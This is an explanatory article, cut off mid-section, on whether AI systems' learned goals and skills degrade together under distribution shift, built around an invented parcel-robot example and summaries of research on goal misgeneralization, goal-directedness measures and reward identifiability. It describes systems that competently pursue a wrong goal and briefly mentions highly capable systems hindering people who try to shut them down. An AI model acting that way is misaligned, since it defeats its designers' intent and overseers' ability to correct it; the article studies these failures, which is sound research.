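# Do learned goals and learned skills degrade together under distribution shift?

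## Goals, skills and distribution shift

Most present-day AI systems get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by engineers. The engineers choose a way to score what the system does, and a learning program adjusts the system, usually a neural network, until it scores highly. People then use the system in settings and on tasks that differ from those it trained on. It may lose its competence there, or it may stay competent but turn out to be pursuing a goal its designers did not want. AI safety researchers disagree about how these two failures relate, and in particular about whether keeping its skills in a new setting is any evidence that a system has the goal its designers intended.

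Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated building, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, training makes actions that led to high reward more likely and other actions less likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent observes.

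Reward shapes the policy only during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that an agent's actions after training no longer depend on the objective that selected it. They depend on whatever rule happened to earn reward in the situations that came up during training. The training distribution consists of those situations and how often each occurred. A distribution shift is a difference between them and the situations the system meets later, and researchers call situations outside the training range out-of-distribution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that for many applications nobody can collect training data that match the conditions of use, so some shift is hard to avoid.

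### A delivery robot and a red door

Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver parcels in office buildings. In every training building, a corridor runs from the lift to a red door at the far end, and the robot earns one point each time it puts a parcel down at the red door. Over thousands of runs, it learns to steer around chairs, wait for people to pass and slow down on wet floors. By the end of training, it delivers nearly every parcel.

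The engineers' intended goal is "take the parcel to the red door", but a policy of "take the parcel to the end of the corridor" would have earned the same points in every building. The end of the corridor is a proxy, something that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not coincide with it later. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which policy training produces depends on the learning method's inductive bias (its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) and on chance, such as the network's random starting settings.

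Now the company sends the robot to a building where the red door is halfway along a corridor that ends in a blank wall. Four things can happen.

| | Intended goal kept | Intended goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill kept** | The robot steers around the furniture, stops at the red door and puts the parcel down. | The robot steers around the furniture just as well, passes the red door and leaves the parcel at the blank wall. |
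| **Skill lost** | The robot turns towards the red door whenever it comes into view, but keeps catching on chairs and never arrives. | The robot circles near the lift or runs into things, and no destination makes sense of its movements. |

The top right cell is goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues a wrong goal after a shift, although the training reward was correct. The bottom row holds the capability failures. "Lost" is a loose word for the right-hand column, since the robot at the blank wall did not switch goals when the door moved. Its policy stayed the same, and the move only revealed which of the two descriptions fitted that policy.

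Other changes, such as laying carpet in the corridor or dimming the lights, would not have made it visible. They test the robot's driving, but the red door is still at the end of the corridor, so both policies take the parcel to the same spot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy-distinguishing" for shifts like moving the door. In these shifts, the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour in a larger share of situations in deployment than in training. The worrying case is when that share is close to zero in training and close to one in deployment. The learning program then has almost no evidence to tell the goals apart, but the deployed system has to choose between them nearly all the time.

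Goal misgeneralisation, by definition, occurs only when the reward was correct. If the company had given the robot points for reaching the end of the corridor, the robot's behaviour in the new building would be the result of the company's own mistake, which researchers call goal misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this distinction and adds that a system can have both problems at once. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because engineers seldom know that a reward was right in every respect. The robot's case is clear because it received points only at red doors.

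### Where the distinction comes from

An earlier version of the red-door example comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who described an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might navigate reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all. Their phrase "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not" applies to an agent that heads for the red objects.

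Their paper dealt mainly with trained networks that search through possible plans and rank them by an objective represented inside the network. A few months later, a short note from the same collaboration, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), gave a wider framing. Mikulik observed that people usually treat robustness, the degree to which a system goes on working in new conditions, as a single quantity, and proposed two axes instead, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". The table above shows the four combinations. Mikulik acknowledged that neither axis had an obvious measure, whereas the single quantity can be measured by the drop in performance between the old conditions and the new.

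One reader of the note asked for any example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Another suggested robots that plan by search. Engineers write the reward by hand, so the robot's goal is known, but the robot still does badly in an unfamiliar setting because its search is too weak to find a good plan. This example clearly belongs in the bottom left cell because a person wrote the goal down. Training a policy produces no such written goal to check.

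In a 2021 workshop abstract, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey used the term "objective robustness failures". In the full paper, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues instead used "goal misgeneralization", a term they took from Shah and colleagues. In their best-known experiment, a video-game agent runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin it was trained to fetch. Shah and colleagues extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system, and added the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If it cannot, they would count the case as a capability failure.

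The term has since come into general use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies it to general-purpose AI systems that receive correct feedback in training but still learn a solution that does not carry over to new situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the more general question of whether knowing how an agent was trained makes it possible to predict what it will pursue in environments it has never encountered.

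### What the word "goal" commits one to

In most of this literature, ascribing a goal to a system assumes very little about what happens inside it. A behavioural objective is the goal that best explains what a system does. Someone can ascribe one to the delivery robot without supposing that the robot is conscious, that it wants anything, or that its network contains a plan with the words "end of corridor". Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. In their usage, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well.

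This notion of a goal is so thin that it arguably applies to everything. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but ascribing that objective to it is uninformative. Ascribing a goal to the robot is useful because it lets us make predictions that could turn out wrong. Someone who has concluded that the robot heads for the ends of corridors can predict where the parcel will be in the next building. Several goals may also fit the same behaviour. The robot might instead be heading for the largest blank surface in view, and testing this would require another building with a large blank surface somewhere other than the end of the corridor.

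Some authors use "goal" in a stronger sense. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) define a policy with "internally-represented goals" as one that consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They consider it an open question how far existing networks without a built-in planner work this way, but the four cells of the table do not depend on the answer.

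### Why competence can make a failure worse

A delivery robot that circles beside a lift delivers nothing, and eventually someone fetches it. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a capability failure risks only accidents caused by incompetence, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

In a small experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner through a simulated world. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost little reward. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Its total reward fell well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would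 usually have earned 0 or 1.

Ngo and colleagues explain why the usual remedy can backfire. Suppose a robot has one learned part that predicts the results of taking a given path and another that rates those results. Better prediction reduces collisions and wrong turns. But if the second part rates the ends of corridors highly, better prediction also gets the parcel to the blank wall faster and more reliably. The robot is then more skilled but does no better, and perhaps worse, at the task its engineers care about.

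Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always good, and that for some systems one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The worry was about systems much more capable than a parcel robot, which could hinder people trying to shut them down. Confusion is not the safer failure in every case. A self-driving car that loses its competence at speed can kill someone, whereas a robot that competently takes a parcel to the wrong end of a corridor is a nuisance. The argument is that as systems become more capable, the harm from incompetence tends to shrink and the harm a wrong goal can do tends to grow.

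### The claim in three strengths

Engineers who watch the robot move smoothly through an unfamiliar building will probably feel reassured about it in general. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, rejects the inference behind this reaction. As the post describes it, a model that acts smart in training usually goes on acting smart elsewhere, and many people expect a model that acts in line with human values to go on doing so for the same reasons. This inference is easier to judge when it is split into three claims.

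The correlation claim is that, across many systems, goals and skills degrade or survive together under distribution shift. The evidence claim is that an observer who sees one system's skills survive should be more confident that it has the intended goal. The sufficiency claim is that surviving skills are enough to trust the goal without testing it separately.

Invented numbers help to distinguish these claims. Suppose the company trains 100 robots independently and tests each one in the building with the moved door. Fifty deliver the parcel to the red door, and 30 drive well but stop at the blank wall. Two head for the red door but never reach it, and 18 break down with no discernible destination. The intended goal has survived in 52 of the 100 robots. It has survived in 50 of the 80 that still drive well, or about 63 per cent, and in 2 of the 20 that don't, or 10 per cent. So the correlation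 claim is true of these robots. The evidence claim is also true, because an engineer who sees a randomly chosen robot drive well should raise her confidence that it has kept the intended goal from 52 per cent to about 63. The sufficiency claim is false, because 30 of the 80 robots that drive well take the parcel to the wrong place.

Of the robots with the intended goal, 96 per cent (50 of 52) kept their skills, compared with about 63 per cent (30 of 48) of the robots without it. The higher the ratio of the first rate to the second, the more strongly good driving suggests that a robot has the intended goal. If robots with either goal cope equally well with new carpet, good driving on carpet is no evidence of which goal they have.

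Writers on advanced AI have mostly argued about a related question, whether goals or skills fail first. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, but nothing comparable pushes the objective, a "free parameter", towards what people want. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares this with the opposite view of Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, and leans towards pessimism himself. Millidge and Pope observe that people generally find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. On their view, an AI could therefore learn human preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

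Neither view settles the three claims. Skills could outlast goals on average and still be some evidence that the goals survived, as with the 100 robots. But Soares's position conflicts with the evidence claim for the most capable systems, because Soares expects alignment to fail just when a system's abilities start to reach far beyond its training. Impressive skill in unfamiliar situations would then be a reason for less confidence in such a system's goal.

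In the invented numbers, most of the correlation comes from the 20 robots that broke down. A broken robot delivers no parcels whatever its goal, so a tester who counted only deliveries would record all 20 as having lost both skill and goal, including the two that were heading for the red door. Skill and goal would then appear to degrade together partly because of the scoring method. The numbers also do not show whether, among the 80 robots that still drive well, the best drivers are more likely than the adequate ones to stop at the red door.

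## How to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill

Counting deliveries is a misleading way to measure a robot's goal, because a robot delivers only if it can reach a door and is heading for the right one. Suppose that in a new batch of 100 robots, 80 still drive well in the building with the moved door, 50 have the intended goal, and skill and goal are independent. Then 40 robots have both, 40 have only the skill, 10 have only the goal and 10 have neither. A tester who infers the goal from deliveries finds it in 40 of the 80 good drivers and in none of the 20 bad ones, although half of each group has it. The tester would report a strong link between skill and goal that comes entirely from the scoring.

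A single failure is also hard to interpret, because a robot that breaks down scores zero whatever its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) call capability a confounder because consistent failure may reflect a missing skill rather than a missing goal.

Researchers need a measure of skill that does not depend on whether the system did what they wanted. The two papers that established the term "goal misgeneralization" give different measures.

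### Agents and devices

The definition used by Langosco and colleagues compares two ways of explaining behaviour. An "agent", in their narrow sense, acts to obtain some reward, while a "device" maps observations to actions. The distinction comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The mechanism is the better explanation for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a neural network that plays Go well, the mechanical description is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

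To apply this idea, an observer starts with a trajectory, written τ, which records what the system observed and did during one run. For each candidate reward R, the observer works out how probable that trajectory would be if the system were pursuing R, allowing for some mistakes. The observer then averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its prior, meaning how plausible it seemed before the run:

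p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

This average is the agent mixture. The device mixture is the same kind of average over possible devices d:

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, the agent mixture gives them a higher probability than the device mixture does. Bayes' rule then indicates which goal the policy is pursuing:

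posterior(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

The rewards with the highest posterior are the best candidates for the behavioural objective.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld, a simulated floor of 20 by 20 squares. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of run instead of training a network. In the training runs, the system took the shortest path to a fixed goal square. In the misgeneralizing runs, the goal moved, but the system still took the shortest path to the old square. The capability-failure runs imitated a policy that had memorised a single route. From an unfamiliar starting square, the system moved at random for 50 steps unless it reached the memorised route and could follow it to the goal. In the robust runs, the system took the shortest path to the goal, wherever the goal was.

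The candidate goals were all the squares the system could reach, and each had the same prior probability. Each device's move depended on the kind of square directly in front of it. The two middle columns below give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Type of run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that the system is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
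| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing runs, the gap of 15.9 means that the agent mixture gave the behaviour a probability about eight million times higher than the device mixture did. Both mixtures predicted the capability failure badly, but the device mixture did slightly better. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system in the capability failure is an agent is about 7 per cent.

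The misgeneralizing and robust runs have the same score in the last column. The comparison of mixtures measures skill because it detects competent pursuit of some goal, but the reward and the posterior are needed to show whether that goal is the intended one. The result is modest, because the researchers scripted runs whose correct labels were obvious. The table shows that the formula matches common sense in clear cases, but not how well it would classify the muddled behaviour of a trained network.

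### Could the system have done what was wanted?

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in much less time than training it from scratch would take. Tuning might mean rewording its instructions or training it briefly on a few examples. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour without tuning is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

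Langosco and colleagues do not impose the first requirement, and a small change to the delivery robot shows why it matters. Suppose the robot has a black-and-white camera. This did no harm in the training buildings, because the red door was always at the end of the corridor. In the new building, doors of several colours line the corridor, and the robot steers neatly past all of them to the blank wall. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the robot competently pursues something and earns no reward. Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure, because no quick tuning will enable the robot to pick out a red door.

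Their paper includes a toy flight-booking assistant with the same kind of limit. It weighs cost, number of stops and whether any flight is at night. Changing the weights can make it choose the most expensive trip, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because the assistant has no feature that counts them.

The definitions can also disagree the other way round. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that moved along walls. Their method classed it as a device with near certainty, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted its path so well. A delivery robot with an equally simple rule, such as "drive forward until something large blocks the way, then put the parcel down", might also be classed as a device. But the robot is very good at taking parcels to the ends of corridors, so it could still be misgeneralizing by Shah and colleagues' criterion.

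The choice of definition therefore affects how closely goals and skills seem to go together. If a tester reclassifies robots like the one with the black-and-white camera from "skill kept, goal lost" to "skill lost", a larger share of the robots still counted as skilled will have the intended goal, even though the robots haven't changed.

A more recent definition requires much more skill. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require the system to act optimally for some other goal in the new conditions while doing very badly on the intended one. This suits their aim of proving theorems, but it excludes a robot that scrapes one chair on its way to the blank wall, because the robot's behavior is not optimal.

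### Three objections

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, as in the bottle-cap example, but both definitions partly guard against such trivial fits. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible. Langosco and colleagues allow only goals of the form "reach this square", none of which predicts random wandering well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) suggests two general remedies: defining goals over the state of the world and excluding the system's own actions, or penalising complicated goals.

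Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that remedies like these go far enough. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would still run if it could only eat the cheese later. Each answer describes a different goal, and the observer has to decide how finely to distinguish between goals. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

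This is a good argument against confidently naming the goal a system has learned, but a weaker one against the narrower judgement that the system is not pursuing the intended goal. An engineer who watches the robot pass ten red doors in a row knows it is not delivering to red doors, even if she cannot tell whether it is heading for the end of the corridor or for the largest blank surface.

The second objection is that the results depend on the priors. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the system headed for a magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a green one. The device mixture scored 64.5 on this path, where lower is again better. An agent mixture that allowed for changes of goal scored 30.3, which made the system almost certainly an agent. An agent mixture in which each agent kept a single goal scored 92.1, which made the device explanation much more likely. Langosco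 and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal, so their test might well class a robot that competently changed its destination halfway as a capability failure. They concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives.

Orseau and colleagues reply that, with a broad enough set of hypotheses, the prior's influence soon fades as the observer sees more behaviour. This holds only when the hypotheses predict different behaviour. If two goals make the observed trajectory equally probable, the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however long the trajectory is. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Watching the robot in more buildings with the red door at the end would therefore not reduce an observer's uncertainty about its goal.

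The third difficulty is computation. The gridworld had at most 400 possible goal squares, and a computer can find the best route to each. Nobody can list every goal a language model might have, let alone work out how a competent system would pursue each one. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that settings with several agents do not fit their framework naturally. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem of several agents with two mice competing for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

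The criterion of Shah and colleagues requires neither priors nor a list of every goal. Its weak point is the word "quickly", because almost any network can learn the task with enough additional training, and at some point the network is learning the skill from the tuning rather than showing a skill it already had. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

Experimenters can avoid much of this if they already suspect a particular proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses two checks to support its claim that low scores reflect a wrong goal. One is the policy's ordinary score in levels where the true goal and the proxy agree, which shows whether it can still play. The other is its score in levels where they differ, calculated as if the proxy were the goal. For the delivery robot, this would mean counting the parcels at both the blank wall and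 the red door. If the robot scores badly on both, it may have lost its skill, or it may be pursuing a proxy nobody has thought of.

### Measures that try to separate effort from ability

Researchers have since proposed numerical scores for how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues' score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A random guess gives each choice a probability of one half, for an average log-probability of −0.69. The best prediction that treats the mouse as an imperfect cheese-seeker averages −0.50, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69,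 and one that moved at random would score 0.

This measure does not separate goal from skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a strong appetite could also score 0.19. The score also depends on where the observer looks. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that "true" goals might be those that still predict behaviour after a distribution shift, but leave this to future work.

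Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability directly. They argue that task performance says more about capability than about goal-directedness, and define the latter as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose separate tests show that the delivery robot can recognise red doors and drive to any given point well enough to make 85 per cent of its deliveries. Random driving would make 5 per cent, and the robot actually makes 15 per cent. Its goal-directedness towards red doors is (15 − 5) / (85 − 5), or about 0.13. It has the necessary skills but is hardly using them for this goal. A robot whose skills allowed at most 15 per cent would score 1 for making the same deliveries.

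The researchers applied this to eight language models in spring 2025, on tasks that involved stacking simulated blocks. The models had to estimate the height of each block from noisy measurements, which they could repeat without limit. All of them took fewer measurements when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but did not. On a task that combined planning with building, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but scored very high on goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

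The method relies on the tester knowing which abilities a task needs, and it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score may come from a lack of effort or from a competing goal, such as a trained habit of keeping answers short.

Arghal and colleagues add evidence from inside the network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate text versions of small mazes, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached its destination in 98.9 per cent of runs in that maze, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have noticed nothing unusual. But it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

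They then trained probes, which are small programs for reading specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its destination, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence could help to detect a goal that remains after a skill has failed. If a model's internal map puts the destination on the wrong square and the model heads for that square, it has failed to locate the destination but may still have the goal of reaching it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the objection about how finely to divide goals also applies to probes, since someone has to decide which goal to probe for.

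### How much surviving skill should change an engineer's mind

With skill and goal measured separately, the evidence claim becomes a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system has the intended goal, once an observer has seen its skill survive:

odds afterwards = odds before × (rate of skill survival with the intended goal / rate of skill survival with another goal)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an engineer starts at even odds (50 per cent) that a system has the intended goal. If skill survives in 90 per cent of systems whether or not they have that goal, the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from seeing it survive. If skill survives in 90 per cent of systems with the intended goal but only 45 per cent of the others, the ratio is 2. The odds become two to one and her confidence rises to 67 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that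 the system is competently pursuing something else.

In the second case, she would learn more from a failure. Ten per cent of systems with the intended goal lose their skill, compared with 55 per cent of the others, so seeing the system fail would cut her confidence that it has the intended goal from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent.

There is also a limit to how much surviving skills can show about a system's goal. If 90 per cent of systems with a wrong goal keep their skills, the ratio cannot be higher than 100/90, or about 1.11, because no survival rate can exceed 100 per cent. From even odds, that raises her confidence to 53 per cent at most. As training methods make skills more robust, including in systems with the wrong goal, this limit falls towards 1 and good performance becomes weaker evidence of what a system is pursuing.

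Repeating a test with a ratio of 1, such as driving on carpet, adds no evidence, but moving the door is much more informative. If 85 per cent of robots with the intended goal then deliver to the red door, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the ratio is 17, and a single delivery there raises the engineer's confidence that the robot has the intended goal from 50 per cent to 94. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by leading it to believe that its grader and its users want different things.

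## What theory says about why goals and skills might separate

The robot's behavior in the training buildings can't show which of the two goals it learned, because both goals earned the same points in every situation it trained on. A short calculation shows how much this leaves undetermined.

### Two rewards and one corridor

The corridor has ten squares, with square 1 beside the lift and square 10 at the far end. At each step the robot either moves one square or puts the parcel down, which ends the run. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by 0.9, so faster deliveries count for more. The "red door" reward gives the robot 1 point for putting the parcel down at the red door, and the "corridor's end" reward gives it 1 point for putting the parcel down on square 10.

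In the training buildings, the red door is on square 10. The robot needs nine steps to reach it, so the best run scores 0.9⁹, or 0.387, under either reward. If the robot catches on a chair and loses five steps, the run scores 0.9¹⁴, or 0.229. Leaving the parcel anywhere else scores 0. Both rewards give every possible run the same score, so training would strengthen the same behaviour whichever one the engineers had used.

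In the new building the red door is on square 5, and the rewards no longer agree.

| What the robot does | Value under "red door" | Value under "corridor's end" |
|---|---|---|
| Drives cleanly to the red door | 0.656 | 0 |
| Catches on a chair, then reaches the red door | 0.387 | 0 |
| Drives cleanly to the blank wall | 0 | 0.387 |
| Catches on a chair, then reaches the blank wall | 0 | 0.229 |

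Avoiding the chair helps a robot achieve either goal, in both the old buildings and the new one. Training therefore gave the robot plenty of evidence that steering was worth learning, but no evidence about where to stop if the door moved.

More than two rewards also fit the training data. For example, a reward could pay w points at the red door and 1 − w points at the corridor's end. In training the two payments always add up to 1, so the data fit every value of w equally well, including −1, which would penalise a delivery to a red door halfway along. With the door on square 5, stopping there is better than continuing to the end only if 0.656w is greater than 0.387(1 − w), which means w must be above about 0.37. Here too, the reward only describes behaviour, and the network need not contain any such number.

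### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. In reward learning, a program infers a reward from people's demonstrations or judgements. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much about that reward remains unknown even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The same mathematical limits apply when an engineer tries to infer a robot's goal from its driving.

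They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward R into observations, such as the behaviour of an expert who maximises R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This is harmless if both rewards give the same result in the intended use. For the delivery robot, f gives the best route in the training buildings, which is the same under both rewards. The intended use is finding the best route in the new building, where the two rewards give different routes.

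Some ambiguity is harmless in every building. Suppose the engineers give each square s a number Φ(s), set to zero once the run has ended, and add a bonus to every step from s to s′:

bonus = 0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting square, which the robot cannot change. The bonuses therefore change every route's total by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. This is called potential shaping. An observer doesn't need to know whether a reward includes such bonuses to work out the robot's best behaviour.

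Perfect behaviour in one environment leaves much more open than that. Skalse and colleagues prove that a second reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ exactly when someone can assign each situation s a value Ψ(s) so that, for every action a,

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

Here γ is the discount, 0.9 for the robot, and the two sides must be equal for exactly the actions that are optimal under R₁. One could pick the values Ψ almost at random, then choose rewards that make the two sides equal for the best actions and let every other action fall short by a little or a lot. So an expert's perfect behaviour shows which actions are best, but not why or by how much.

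A small change in the environment can make the leftover ambiguity matter. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 10 per cent of its moves on wet floors. The true reward is −1 for a slip and 0 for a clean move, which averages −0.1 per move. A reward of +8 for a slip and −1 for a clean move has the same average, so the robot's best behaviour in training is the same under both. In a building where half of all moves on wet floors slip, the true reward averages −0.5 and the second averages +3.5, so a robot with the second reward would do best to seek out wet patches.

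Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different results in the two environments, a reward inferred from optimal behaviour in the first may give that action any average value in the second. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, such as whether a move slips or succeeds. If the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

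Human judgements can reveal more than demonstrations. In one common method, a person watches two runs and picks the better one. If G₁ and G₂ are the runs' total rewards and β measures how reliable the person is, a standard model of the choice is

probability of picking run 2 = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

With β = 1, the person picks a run that is better by 1 point about 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 2 points about 88 per cent of the time. The frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is, whereas a person who never erred would reveal only the order. Under this model, unlimited comparisons of fragments of every kind determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. But if people compare only whole runs from the usual starting points, the rewards for situations those runs never reach, such as a red door halfway along a corridor, remain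 completely undetermined. Real raters' mistakes don't follow this formula exactly, and real datasets are finite, so these results are upper limits on what a method could learn.

Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. For the delivery robot, one training building with the door on square 5 would distinguish the two rewards, since only one of them is given for stopping there. Distinguishing "red door" from "anything red" would also require a building with a red cupboard.

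Friedl and colleagues frame the problem as an impossibility result about training. Suppose the training environment fits both the intended goal and one that leads to much worse results elsewhere, and the training method favors no agent over another if both perform perfectly in training. Then the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal after a shift, because that agent also performs perfectly in training.

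The result shows that this can happen, but not how often. Actual training methods favour some rules over others. Neural networks tend to settle on simpler ones, for example. Two networks with equal scores on the training data can still compute their answers in essentially different ways and so generalize differently. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude from this that standard testing cannot provide enough assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. There is also no general reason for a learning method's biases, or chance, to favour the goal the designers had in mind.

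### Why robust skill needs a world model but not the right goal

Training data may constrain skills more than goals, because an agent must get certain things right to cope with enough different conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of what causes what, not just what occurs together.

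They measure how well an agent copes by its regret:

regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent's policy

The shifts here are interventions, in which something outside the system changes a variable, such as how wet a floor is. For almost all environments of the kind studied, an agent with zero regret under every such shift must have learned the causal model exactly. An agent with small regret must have learned an approximate model, and the possible error grows in proportion to the regret.

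The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, and a simplified case shows how. A program decides whether to put a waterproof cover on each parcel. The cover costs 0.3 points, and a wet floor costs 1 point if the parcel has no cover, so the cover is worth using when the chance of a wet floor is above 0.3. In ordinary conditions the program leaves the cover off. An experimenter now tells it that someone will flood the floor in a share q of runs, and raises q until the program starts to use the cover. Say this happens at q = 0.125. If p is the program's estimate of how often floors are wet anyway, then at the switching point

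0.125 + 0.875p = 0.3

and p must be 0.2. The experimenter has worked out what the program "believes" about floors without looking inside it. Similar experiments on the causes of wet floors, such as the cleaners' timetable, would recover the rest of its model.

This calculation requires knowing the penalties. Otherwise, the experimenter could explain the switch equally well by supposing that the program expects wet floors 40 per cent of the time and treats using the cover as a 0.475-point penalty. More experiments could separate these explanations, but the theorem doesn't require this because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's goal is known and exclude shifts that change it. Friedl and colleagues point to this gap and say that an agent may adopt a goal that matches the training objective during training but is unrelated to it elsewhere.

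The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions or the choice of a cover, but Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents that act on the world. If it does, the theorem applies both to a delivery robot that reaches the end of the corridor in every building and to one that always reaches the red door, because each has low regret by the standard of its own goal. Each robot must then have a good model of whatever affects its getting there.

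Richens and Everitt also prove, in the other direction, that an agent with a full causal model can work out the best policy for any goal defined over that model's variables, without more data. Most of what a robot knows about reaching the blank wall would be just as useful for reaching the red door. But the guarantee covers only variables that influence the agent's score. If door colour never affects a robot's score, the robot need not have learned anything about it.

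The knowledge behind a skill can serve either the intended goal or a wrong one. Better predictions only made Ngo and colleagues' robot more reliable at taking the parcel to the blank wall. When the knowledge serves both goals equally well, the skill's survival under distribution shift is no evidence about the goal.

One theoretical reason to expect a correlation is that varied training can improve both goals and skills. A robot trained in many kinds of building needs a better model of buildings, and if the door's position also varies, the robot gets evidence about where to stop.

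### Is competence an easier target than good values?

None of these theorems shows how often goals and skills separate or which usually fails first. The essays on that question differ on a few premises.

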